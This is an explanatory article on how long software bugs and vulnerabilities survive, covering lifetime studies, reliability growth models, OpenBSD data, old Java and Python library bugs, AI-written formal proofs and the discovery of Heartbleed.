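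That would leave an improvement of about five percentage points over four years, and part of it could come from changes in tagging. Qu credits automated testing, better analysis tools and more reviewers for the rise. These may well have helped, but her data cannot show how much, or whether there was any improvement in the years before the tag.

### Why the averages differ

Before any of these studies, Corbet worked out the lifetimes of 80 kernel vulnerabilities by hand in 2010, and the kernel developer Kees Cook did the same for 557 in 2016. Li and Paxson report an average lifetime of about five years from such hand counts of kernel flaws in Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

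Two further studies used automated methods. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) traced vulnerabilities in over a thousand GitHub projects. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined the kernel's long-term versions, which maintainers patch for years.

| Study | What it covers | Start of the lifetime | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
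|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | 123,696 kernel bugs | commit named in the tag | about 260 | about 770 |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities, 682 projects | latest change to the repaired lines | 438 (median of project medians) | – |
| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 vulnerabilities, 1,096 projects | last commit that contributed to the flaw | 511 | 948 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 vulnerabilities, 11 projects | first introducing commit, or an estimate | 1,078 | 1,501 |
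| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 kernel CVEs, many counted several times | introducing commit found by a kernel tool | 1,976 | – |

The choice of starting point explains much of the difference. Li and Paxson deliberately used a lower bound, yet a third of the vulnerabilities they studied had lasted more than three years. The oldest, in the Kerberos login system, had been there for over 21 years when developers fixed it in January 2016. Li and Paxson's median also gives every project equal weight, and most of the projects had only one vulnerability.

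Iannone and colleagues measured lifetimes from the last contributing commit because they consider a vulnerability incomplete until that point. In 61 per cent of cases they found more than one contributing commit, and in those cases the first came an average of 1,520 days before the last. Measuring from the first would raise their mean lifetime from 948 days to about 1,870, above the mean of Alexopoulos and colleagues. It would also add errors, since about a third of the commits that Iannone and colleagues checked by hand had not contributed to the vulnerability.

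A project's popularity, measured by its number of GitHub stars, correlated only weakly with how long its vulnerabilities lasted. But stars reflect how many people like a project, which is a poor measure of how much they run, test or read its code.

Przymus and colleagues found the longest lifetimes, partly because of their method. They treated a vulnerability as a separate case for each kernel version it affected, which gave 32,857 cases, or about five per CVE. An old flaw usually affects more versions than a recent one, so it adds more cases. They also measured each lifetime until the fix reached the long-term version, which may be some time after developers corrected the main kernel.

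Their median lifetime was 1,112 days in the newest long-term version and 2,677 in the oldest. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a long-term version receives fixes but few new features, so most of its flaws are at least as old as the version itself. Przymus and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for censoring, but it can only account for known vulnerabilities that still await a fix, not flaws that nobody has found.

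The meaning of "kernel CVE" has broadened too. In February 2024 the kernel project took over the numbering of its own vulnerabilities and began to issue about ten times as many CVEs. A small team now reviews every commit to the stable versions and, as a guiding principle, gives a CVE to anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". The netfilter leak received one, according to a copy of Westphal's patch for the openEuler system. Earlier studies of kernel CVEs covered a narrower set of flaws.

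Fixes are usually small. Half of those that Przymus and colleagues examined added no more than four lines. But a known flaw can still go unfixed or undisclosed for a long time. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues compared disclosure dates with the earliest related activity on GitHub for 20,951 CVEs. The gap was a year or more in 15.4 per cent of cases.

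They studied 94 of these slow cases in detail. The median time to a patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. In 65 cases, the entry in the official vulnerability database appeared long after the fix, usually for no recorded reason. In 27, maintainers gave the report a low priority, worked on other things or doubted that the flaw was a security problem. For example, a user reported a flaw in the monitoring program Glances in February 2017. The maintainers accepted the report, postponed the work through at least seven planned releases, and fixed the flaw in July 2021. The flaw was not latent during those four years, because the maintainers knew about it.

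## Fault discovery over time at IBM and in OpenBSD

A bug's lifetime in days does not measure how much use it took to expose the bug. Few developers know how much people use their software, but IBM did, because it charged customers based on machine use. As Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a small set of IBM records is therefore one of the few public sources that relate bugs to use.

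Edward Adams of IBM analysed those records in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for defects that had never caused them problems, which depends on how often each defect would cause a problem if left unfixed. Adams assumed that each defect causes problems at random, at its own constant rate per month of running time. He then worked out what mixture of rates would account for the records.

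When many machines run the same code, a defect can be found even if it is so rare that no single customer would expect to see it. Suppose 1,000 machines each run a program for ten years, for 10,000 years of use in total. If a defect shows up twice in that time, its rate is about once in 5,000 years. Adams estimated that about a third of the defects in IBM's products were at least this rare. Most of the problems came from a small number of frequent defects, which customers usually ran into early. A defect that shows up every two years causes as many problems as 2,500 defects that each show up once in 5,000 years.

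Adams concluded that once a program had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer should ignore most newly found defects until they caused trouble. Fixes take work to install, and some introduce new defects. This advice makes sense for defects that people run into by chance, but it is riskier for vulnerabilities, because an attacker can deliberately supply the rare input that triggers them.

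### Models that treat all bugs alike

A reliability growth model is a formula that predicts future failures from the dates of past failures and fixes. In one of the earliest, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with *N* bugs and each adds the same amount, *φ*, to the failure rate:

failure rate after *i* fixes = *φ* × (*N* − *i*)

With 100 bugs that each cause a failure every two years on average, the program initially fails 50 times a year. Each fix lowers that rate by 0.5, so after 63 fixes it is 18.5 failures a year.

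Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 applies the same idea to time. It gives the number of bugs that people can expect to have found by time *t*:

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the total number of bugs and *b* is the rate at which each hidden bug surfaces. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 0.5 a year, people find 100 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 63 bugs, in the first two years. They find another 23 in the next two, and after ten years, probably at most one is left.

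Both models assume that every hidden bug is equally likely to be the next one found, but some of the defects Adams studied caused failures thousands of times as often as others. The first fixes tend to remove the bugs that cause failures most often, so they lower the failure rate a lot, while later fixes barely change it.

An invented example shows how misleading the equal-step assumption can be. A program has 40 bugs. Ten of them each cause a failure once a year on average, ten once in 10 years, ten once in 100 years and ten once in 1,000 years. Testers fix each bug the first time it causes a failure. The average results are:

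| Years of testing | Bugs left | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 33 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.046 |

Fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to the failure rates at the start and after one year would give a total of only 13 bugs in the program. The model would also predict that, after ten years of testing, the program would fail once in 500 years. In fact, it would still have 23 bugs then and fail about once every two years.

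*Software reliability* measured how often individual bugs occurred by running the same programs many times on fresh random inputs. The rates varied widely, which the researchers said invalidated many popular models. They also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they fixed more bugs, so each fix lowered the rate by a similar percentage. In the table, ten fixes cut it to about a tenth.

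Researchers have proposed many other models. A 1987 textbook described 18, and according to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models*, there is still too little data to be confident that any of them works in general.

### Why failure rates fall only as 1/t

In the table, the failure rate is roughly 4.7 divided by the number of years of testing. Brady, Anderson and Ball argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that large programs in general behave this way. If a bug makes a proportion *E* of tests fail, the chance that it survives *t* random tests is e^(−*Et*), which falls quickly once *t* is larger than 1 ÷ *E*. But once testers have removed the frequent bugs, most of the remaining failures come from rarer bugs, which take longer to find. So although each bug's chance of survival falls exponentially, the total failure rate is about *k* ÷ *t*, where *k* is a constant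 for the program. Doubling the time between failures therefore requires doubling the total testing time.

This requires a wide range of defect frequencies, which Brady and colleagues found in Adams's tables. Among the more frequent defects, the number of defects roughly tripled with each tenfold drop in frequency. The number levelled off among the rarest defects, as it did in the invented program.

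Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, reached a similar result with simpler mathematics. A bug with failure rate *λ* is still in the program after time *t* with probability e^(−*λt*), so on average it adds *λ*e^(−*λt*) to the program's failure rate. That amount is small for very rare bugs, which seldom cause a failure, and for very frequent ones, which testers have almost certainly fixed. It is largest when *λ* = 1 ÷ *t*, and then equals 1 ÷ (e × *t*). A program that started with *N* bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most:

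*N* ÷ (e × *t*)

For the 40 bugs in the example, the limit after ten years is 40 ÷ 27.2, or about 1.5 failures a year, three times the actual rate. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with test data from an experiment that had uncovered 31 bugs, and most of the times between failures were at least as long as the limit predicted. The formula requires a separate estimate of *N* and holds only if people keep using the program in much the same way.

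In practice, the way a program is used changes. Brady and colleagues describe how a team tests a program until failures become rare, then passes it to another tester, who often finds several important bugs quickly. The first team had removed only the bugs that its own tests triggered. Customers may also use the program in ways that neither tester tried, so a low failure rate in testing is a poor guide to how it will perform for them.

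People run rarely used code less often, but for the same reason they have found fewer of its bugs. Brady and colleagues calculate that these two effects cancel out, so rarely used parts of a program can contribute as much to its failure rate as heavily used parts.

The vulnerability data that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied would almost never include a flaw that would take centuries to surface by chance. The exponential curve they fitted to vulnerability lifetimes therefore need not contradict the findings above, even though it implies that every vulnerability has the same chance of discovery.

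### The S-curve for vulnerabilities

Ordinary bugs often cause failures when people use a program. People are more likely to find vulnerabilities by looking for them, so the rate of discovery depends on how many people are looking and how well they know the program.

Alhazmi and Malaiya built this into a vulnerability discovery model in 2005. If a program has *B* vulnerabilities in total and people have found *y* of them, then:

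discovery rate = *A* × *y* × (*B* − *y*)

where *A* is a constant. If *B* is 100, the rate is 900*A* when people have found 10 vulnerabilities, 2,500*A* at 50 and 900*A* again at 90. A graph of the total found so far has the shape of a stretched letter S, with slow growth at first, then faster growth, then a levelling off. The Register (2006) gives the reasoning behind the slow start, which is that few people have a new program and few know much about it.

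The model includes no measure of effort. It uses the number of vulnerabilities already found as a proxy for the attention a program receives. In the model, the curve levels off at the end because few vulnerabilities are left. But it would also level off if users and attackers moved to a newer product and stopped looking at the old one. The models in the first section that use market share or months of use instead of calendar time are meant to avoid this problem.

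Alhazmi and Malaiya applied their model to Windows 98 and Windows NT 4.0. The computer scientist Andy Ozment later objected that the model assumes the code never changes, and that nobody had tested it on software that went through several versions. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) describes this objection and reports that its own data, from 38 software packages, support an S-shaped curve but do not match the three phases in Alhazmi and Malaiya's version.

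### Does finding vulnerabilities use them up?

Companies and volunteers spend much effort finding vulnerabilities, partly in the hope of leaving fewer for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that this works. If it does, people should find fewer vulnerabilities in a given version of a program as it ages.

He took his data from ICAT, a US government database, and dated each vulnerability from the release of the earliest version listed as affected. He then counted quarterly discoveries in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None had a statistically significant trend, and the Windows figures were so irregular that he could not fit the Goel–Okumoto model to them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by their year of introduction, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

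Rescorla also fitted the model to all 1,391 vulnerabilities together, although he knew that the newest programs would exaggerate the decline because they could not yet have old vulnerabilities. The fit gave an average lifetime of 48.6 months, or a half-life of about 2.8 years. It also gave a total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, which would leave only about 130 undiscovered in dozens of widely used products. That number is hard to believe, and it is the same kind of underestimate as in the invented example.

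He concluded that the rate of discovery might not be falling. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explained that, if so, nobody could make a version of a program more secure after its release, however many patches they issued.

Rescorla went further and asked whether researchers should publish the vulnerabilities they find. Publication helps attackers, because many owners are slow to install the fix. Silence is harmful only if an attacker later finds the same flaw and uses it in secret before it becomes public. By his calculation, publishing reduces the total damage only if:

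*p* × (*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) > *C*ₚ

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, *C*ₛ is the damage from secret attacks and *C*ₚ is the damage after publication. If secret attacks would add a quarter to the damage, *p* must be above 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent. But if a program has practically unlimited vulnerabilities, the chance that two people find the same one is tiny.

The argument depends on how much damage secret attacks do. Rescorla thought the damage was limited, partly because of an estimate that vulnerabilities known only to attackers become public within about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found an average of 312 days, which makes keeping quiet about vulnerabilities look considerably more dangerous.

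Rescorla found no significant trend, but that does not show that the rate of discovery was constant, especially with only 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. He acknowledged that his data were poor and that he could not measure how hard people had searched.

### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. If the supply of vulnerabilities was not shrinking there, it presumably was not in less careful projects either.

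In "Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?", Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD in the seven and a half years after version 2.3 was released in May 1998. They read earlier versions of the source code to find when each vulnerability first appeared, and chose the earliest possible date when in doubt. Of the 140, 87 (62 per cent) were already in version 2.3, and they called these "foundational".

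At least 61 per cent of the code in the last version Ozment and Schechter studied had also not changed since version 2.3. They concluded that most vulnerabilities were old because most of the code was old, not because the old code was worse. The old code may even have been slightly better, since it averaged about 74 per cent of the code across all fifteen versions but had a smaller share of the reported vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues later found the same in the projects they studied.

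People took 961 days, or 2.6 years, to report half of the 87 foundational vulnerabilities. The true median is higher, because some had not yet been found. The count also starts at the release of version 2.3, although some of the flaws must have been older.

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. When Ozment and Schechter divided the period into eight parts, the counts were too small to show the shape of the decline. An exponential curve, an S-curve or a straight line could each have fitted.

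Of seven reliability growth models they tried, only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably. In this model the discovery rate falls as 1/*t* after an initial period, much as Brady and colleagues would expect. The estimated rate fell from about 19 foundational vulnerabilities a year at the start of the study to about 9 at the end. In a model of this kind, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so if the first took about seven years, the next would take about fourteen.

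Ozment and Schechter also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the foundational vulnerabilities. This figure is less reliable than the decline because the model, in its usual form, sets no upper limit on the number of discoveries and so has no total from which to calculate a percentage.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in the length of the records may explain some of the disagreement. In the OpenBSD data, a standard trend test first showed evidence of a decline after four years, and the result was firmly significant only after six. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat, so he could easily have missed a decline of the same size. But he also found no clear decline for Windows NT or Solaris, where he had nearly seven years of data and more than 100 vulnerabilities for each.

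Ozment and Schechter attributed Rescorla's finding of no fall in discoveries to the ICAT database, which often failed to list old versions as affected. Rescorla knew about these omissions and pointed out that they would make discoveries appear to fall faster than they really did, so they cannot easily explain his result.

The products also differed. OpenBSD's developers searched their own code for flaws and may have reduced the number left to find more than Microsoft or Sun did at the time. A slow 1/*t* decline could also produce both results, because it is hard to distinguish from a constant rate with only a few years of irregular data.

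But none of these studies could measure effort, so OpenBSD reports may have fallen partly because people searched less. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in the number of fixes in those projects may therefore reflect changes in staff as much as changes in the number of flaws, although more flaws could also draw in more people to fix them.

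A longer record of OpenBSD does not settle this. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and collected 263 vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release, which they interpreted as a sign that OpenBSD was becoming more secure. But the decline is partly an effect of censoring, because they counted every flaw later found in a release, and people had had twenty years to find flaws in the oldest releases but only months for the newest. One bug stayed in OpenBSD for 27 years before an AI model found it.

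In newly added code, the number of vulnerabilities per line rose and fell without a clear trend, so Shi and colleagues saw no sign that OpenBSD's programmers were writing safer code than before. The median vulnerability lifetime in their data was 477 days, about half of Ozment and Schechter's figure. Much of the difference probably comes from their dating method, which gives the same kind of lower bound as Li and Paxson's.

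### The quiet period after release

If people find the easiest flaws first, they should find vulnerabilities fastest just after a release. Clark and colleagues checked this for 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They compared the time from a release to its first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

Clark and colleagues found that the first interval, which they called the "honeymoon", was the longer one in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 per cent. It would be longer in about half of the releases if the rate of discovery were constant, and in fewer than half if the rate were falling. Half of the releases went at least 110 days without a reported vulnerability.

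In 77 per cent of cases, the first flaw found also affected at least one earlier version, so it had gone unnoticed through a previous release. Clark and colleagues concluded that in these early months, the time to the first discovery depends more on how well attackers know the program than on the quality of its code. As evidence, they found that the honeymoon was relatively shorter when the first flaw was in code from an earlier version, which attackers had had more time to study. They warn that reusing old code can therefore help attackers, even if the code has a good reputation.

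Learning is a plausible reason for the quiet period, but there are others. New releases have few users at first, as in Alhazmi and Malaiya's explanation of the S-curve. People also often report vulnerabilities in batches, as Rescorla noticed in the ICAT data. A researcher who finds one flaw may look for similar ones nearby and report several within days, which would shorten the second interval even if nobody knew the program any better. The 700 results are also not fully independent, because one old flaw can be the first reported in several releases of the same program.

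## Old bugs in binary search and library sorting code

Programming languages come with standard libraries of ready-made code for common jobs such as searching and sorting. Almost every program relies on this code, so it gets more exposure than nearly any other. Yet three bugs stayed in the standard libraries of Java and Python for between nine and about twenty years. All three caused failures only with unusually large amounts of data. One was discovered when somebody's program broke, and researchers found the other two while trying to prove mathematically that the code was correct.

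### Binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item. If that item is too small, the program discards the first half of the list, and if it is too large, the second half. It then repeats this on what is left. Because each step halves the list, searching a billion items takes about 30 steps.

The program keeps track of the remaining part with two numbers, *low* and *high*, which are the positions of its first and last items. It calculates the middle position as:

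middle = (*low* + *high*) ÷ 2

This is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But Java stores each position in 32 bits, which can represent whole numbers only from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the upper limit causes an integer overflow, wrapping round to the negative end of the range as if the computer had subtracted 2³² (4,294,967,296).

Suppose *low* is 1,100,000,000 and *high* is 1,200,000,000, both slightly above 2³⁰. Their sum should be 2,300,000,000, but the computer gets −1,994,967,296, and half of that is −997,483,648. No list has an item at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, while a C program may read an unrelated part of memory, with unpredictable results.

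Joshua Bloch, who wrote the Java version, made the bug widely known. Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra* that it had been in Java's library for about nine years when it broke someone's program. The same mistake was in a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his book *Programming Pearls* two decades earlier. Bentley's proof assumed that the line sets the middle to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not for 32-bit integers.

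The bug can appear only when a list has more than about a billion items and the search moves into its second half, because positions in the first half are too small to cause an overflow. A billion 32-bit numbers take up about four gigabytes. Bloch writes that a list of this length was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. In some of the Java bugs that Kondo and colleagues examined, a later commit made harmless code harmful, but this bug became possible to trigger without any change to the code, as computers gained enough memory to hold such long lists.

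One way to fix the bug is to calculate *low* + (*high* − *low*) ÷ 2. In the example, this is 1,100,000,000 + 50,000,000, and no step exceeds the limit. Bloch also suggested a repair for C, but in 2008 Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that it was wrong too. The repair still let the sum overflow before correcting it, and the C standard does not define what happens after such an overflow.

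### TimSort

Tim Peters wrote the sorting method TimSort for Python in 2002, and Bloch later adapted it for Java. Android also adopted it. The University of Groningen (2017) estimated that the number of computers, phones and cloud services using it was well into the billions.

Real data often contain stretches that are already in order, called runs, and TimSort takes advantage of them. It finds the runs one by one, extends the very short ones, and merges neighbouring runs until only one is left. It also records the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. Each waiting run is supposed to be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. When a new run breaks this rule, TimSort merges runs to restore it.

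The rule limits how many runs can wait at once. If the last two runs have 17 and 16 items, the three before them must have at least 87, 52 and 34. The lengths grow so quickly that 40 waiting runs would contain more items than the largest array Java allows. Java therefore reserved space for 40 run lengths, and for fewer when the array was small.

However, the code checked the rule only for the last few runs. Suppose runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 items are waiting and a run of 30 is added. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks that 80 is more than 45 + 30 and that 45 is more than 30, but stops without checking the run of 120, which is now less than 80 + 45 and breaks the rule.

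This does no harm by itself, because TimSort still sorts the array correctly. The program crashes only if the rule fails so often that the waiting runs outgrow the space reserved for them. In Java, that took an array of 67,108,864 items arranged in a complicated pattern that left 41 runs waiting. Such an array is unlikely to occur by accident, but an attacker could build one to crash a program.

The Java developers had already fixed a symptom of this bug without finding the cause. For some medium-sized arrays they had reserved space for 19 run lengths, but an array of 65,536 items could need 21. After a bug report, they raised the number from 19 to 24, which was enough for arrays of this size but left the incomplete check in place.

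In 2015, de Gouw, de Boer and three colleagues found the cause using KeY, a tool for proving Java programs correct. They had already used it on two simpler sorting methods and wanted a harder challenge. KeY requires a specification of what must be true before and after each part of the program runs. It then works through the code with symbols that can represent any value, instead of running it on particular data.

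To prove that TimSort never runs out of space, the team needed to show that merging always restores the rule. Within an afternoon of writing a precise specification, they found that it sometimes doesn't. The failed proof in KeY also showed that the rule breaks at the fourth run from the end, which the code never checked.

The team added a check of that run and proved that the corrected code finishes without this crash. The proof took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of them entered by hand. It covered 15 methods (separate pieces of the program) but not the two that do the merging, because KeY ran out of memory on them. So the team did not prove that the array comes out in the right order.

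Python's developers quickly adopted the extra check, which fixed a bug that had been in their code for 13 years. Java's developers kept the incomplete check and enlarged the reserved space again. In 2018, researchers studying TimSort's speed found another error in that repair and worked out a correction.

A proof attempt can also reveal wrong documentation in correct code. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich used KeY to prove that Java's other main sorting routine works, but they found that a rule its programmers had written into the source code was false. A programmer who later relied on that rule could have introduced a new bug.

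### Java's LinkedList

Another overflow was in LinkedList, a Java list in which each item contains references to the items before and after it. The list can grow until the computer runs out of memory, but Java stores the number of items in a 32-bit field called "size". Adding an item to a list of 2,147,483,647 changes the size to −2,147,483,648. If the list reaches 4,294,967,296 items, the size returns to zero, as if the list were empty.

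*Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2020) describes how Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues found a bug about twenty years old while trying to prove Java's LinkedList class correct. Java's documentation requires the reported size to stay at 2,147,483,647 for any longer list, but the code did not do this. On such lists, 22 of the 25 methods that every Java list must provide can misbehave. Some crash, while others give a wrong result without warning.

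A list of that length needs more than 50 gigabytes for its references alone, so few people would have had a chance to notice the bug. Hiep and colleagues reported it to the security team at Oracle, which maintains Java, and proved that a version that avoids the overflow is correct.

### What a proof leaves out

A test shows that a program worked on one input, and years of use show that it worked on the inputs people happened to supply. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, including ones nobody has tried, so it is as strong for a new program as for one that people have used for twenty years.

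But a proof can miss bugs if its specification is inaccurate or incomplete. Bentley's argument failed because it assumed numbers had no upper limit, whereas the proofs in KeY included Java's 32-bit arithmetic. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program never crashes, a program that returns items in the wrong order can satisfy it.

Most proofs also assume that the tools around the program are correct. KeY analyses source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it, so a faulty compiler could introduce a bug after the proof. CompCert, a compiler for C, has its own proof, which is eight times as long as the compiler according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

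Even a formally verified program usually depends on unverified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found bugs in several systems whose central parts had proofs. Many were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. After the binary search bug, Bloch had similarly written that programmers must test a program even if they have proved it correct.

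### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs long took too much expert work for most software projects. AI models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the work took only a few weeks.

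Nobody has to read those 180 million lines to trust them, because a small program checks every step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow. In this project, the checker was the core of Rocq, an established proof tool. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained that such checking makes AI well suited to writing proofs, since a model that writes nonsense has to try again.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each already had small test programs for fuzzing, and Anthropic and Theorem turned what these programs check into specifications. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs show that 239 such programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size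 has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

Claude could not prove this for every library as it stood, because some had bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. Where Claude had to patch the code first, the proof applies only to the patched version, so it does not protect people who still run the old one. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove.

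A proof with this limit on input size could be correct and still miss all three bugs above. A program that reads at least one byte per item needs at least 64 megabytes of input to fill the TimSort array, and the other two bugs need far more items.

The proofs do not depend on a compiler, because Claude worked on the compiled machine code. But that code was for RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar kind of proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. The RISC-V proofs also assume that each program does one thing at a time, so they do not rule out race conditions in programs that use a library in several simultaneous operations. They do not cover faulty hardware either.

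A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proving that a library has no logic bugs requires a fuller specification that also defines the right answers. Claude proved one such result, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard.

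Many programs have no precise standard to compare them with. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the real Python. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all in known edge cases.

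In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Their firm sells verification services, so it has an interest in that view, but the old library bugs support it. In TimSort and LinkedList, the programmers had already written down the rule that the code broke, so the remaining task was to check the code against it.

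## Heartbleed's two years in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source library that programs use to encrypt their internet connections. It implements TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, and the popular web servers Apache and Nginx rely on OpenSSL. Heartbleed was a vulnerability in the library that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. Like the TimSort and LinkedList bugs, it broke a written rule, but a short message with a false length could trigger it.

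### The missing length check

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defined a "heartbeat" message that lets a computer check whether the other end of a quiet connection is still there. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other sends the same data back. Heartbeats are useful mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that have no other way to check. Ordinary websites did not need them, but OpenSSL switched them on by default.

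Robin Seggelmann, then a graduate student in Germany, also wrote the heartbeat code for OpenSSL. The standard required programs to discard any heartbeat whose stated length was too large for the message, but his code did not check the length. It copied as many bytes as the sender had stated, starting from the data it had received. If someone sent 4 bytes and stated a length of 40,000, the server returned the 4 bytes and the next 39,996 bytes in its memory. Programmers call this a buffer over-read. The length field had two bytes, so one reply could contain up to 64 kilobytes, according to OpenSSL's advisory (2014).

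That memory could contain passwords, pieces of other people's messages or the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site. The internet company CloudFlare challenged the public to steal the key from a test server, and The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) reports that two people did. The fix was a few lines of code that compare the stated length with the real one.

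### Two discoveries in twelve days

Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed the code and added it to the project at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2011. His commit message lists Seggelmann as the author and Henson as the only reviewer (Henson, 2011). OpenSSL released the code in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, gives a timeline of the flaw's discovery and disclosure. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April and told Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a fix that day.

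Heartbleed's code lifetime was therefore 828 days, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL's vulnerabilities.

Heartbleed was discovered twice within twelve days, after two years with no discoveries. Any second independent discovery had to come within 17 days of Mehta's, because the flaw was then disclosed and other teams no longer had to search for it. It is still surprising that a second team, Codenomicon, found the flaw in that time. The flaw had been in released versions for 737 days when Mehta found it. At a constant rate of one discovery per 737 days, the chance of another in the next 17 would be about 17 ÷ 737, or 2.3 per cent.

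It seems more likely that the flaw had become easier to find, or that more people were looking. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that Mehta's team found the flaw by reviewing the source code, while Codenomicon used a new extension to its fuzzer. Apple had fixed a serious flaw in its TLS code earlier that year, which may have drawn attention to similar libraries. But a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain, and people remember a case like this partly because of the coincidence.

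If two teams that reported the flaw found it so close together in time, someone else could have found it earlier and kept quiet.

### The search for earlier attacks

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most visited websites had been vulnerable to Heartbleed, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because nobody had counted vulnerable sites before the disclosure, and many owners installed the fix within hours.

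The upper limit on the share of https sites initially vulnerable comes from a scan two days after the disclosure. Sixty per cent of the https sites supported heartbeats, and 91 per cent of those ran web server software known to be affected, which gives about 55 per cent. The lower limit comes from an earlier survey, in which 32.6 per cent of sites supported newer versions of TLS that had arrived in OpenSSL together with heartbeats. Of these, 72.7 per cent ran affected software, which gives 24 per cent. At the time of the scan, 11 per cent of https sites were still vulnerable, and 3 per cent still were almost two months after the disclosure.

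A Heartbleed attack left no trace in a server's ordinary logs, but it would appear in a full recording of network traffic. Durumeric and colleagues searched such recordings from four networks and found no attacks before the disclosure. The first came less than 22 hours after the disclosure, and by the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines.

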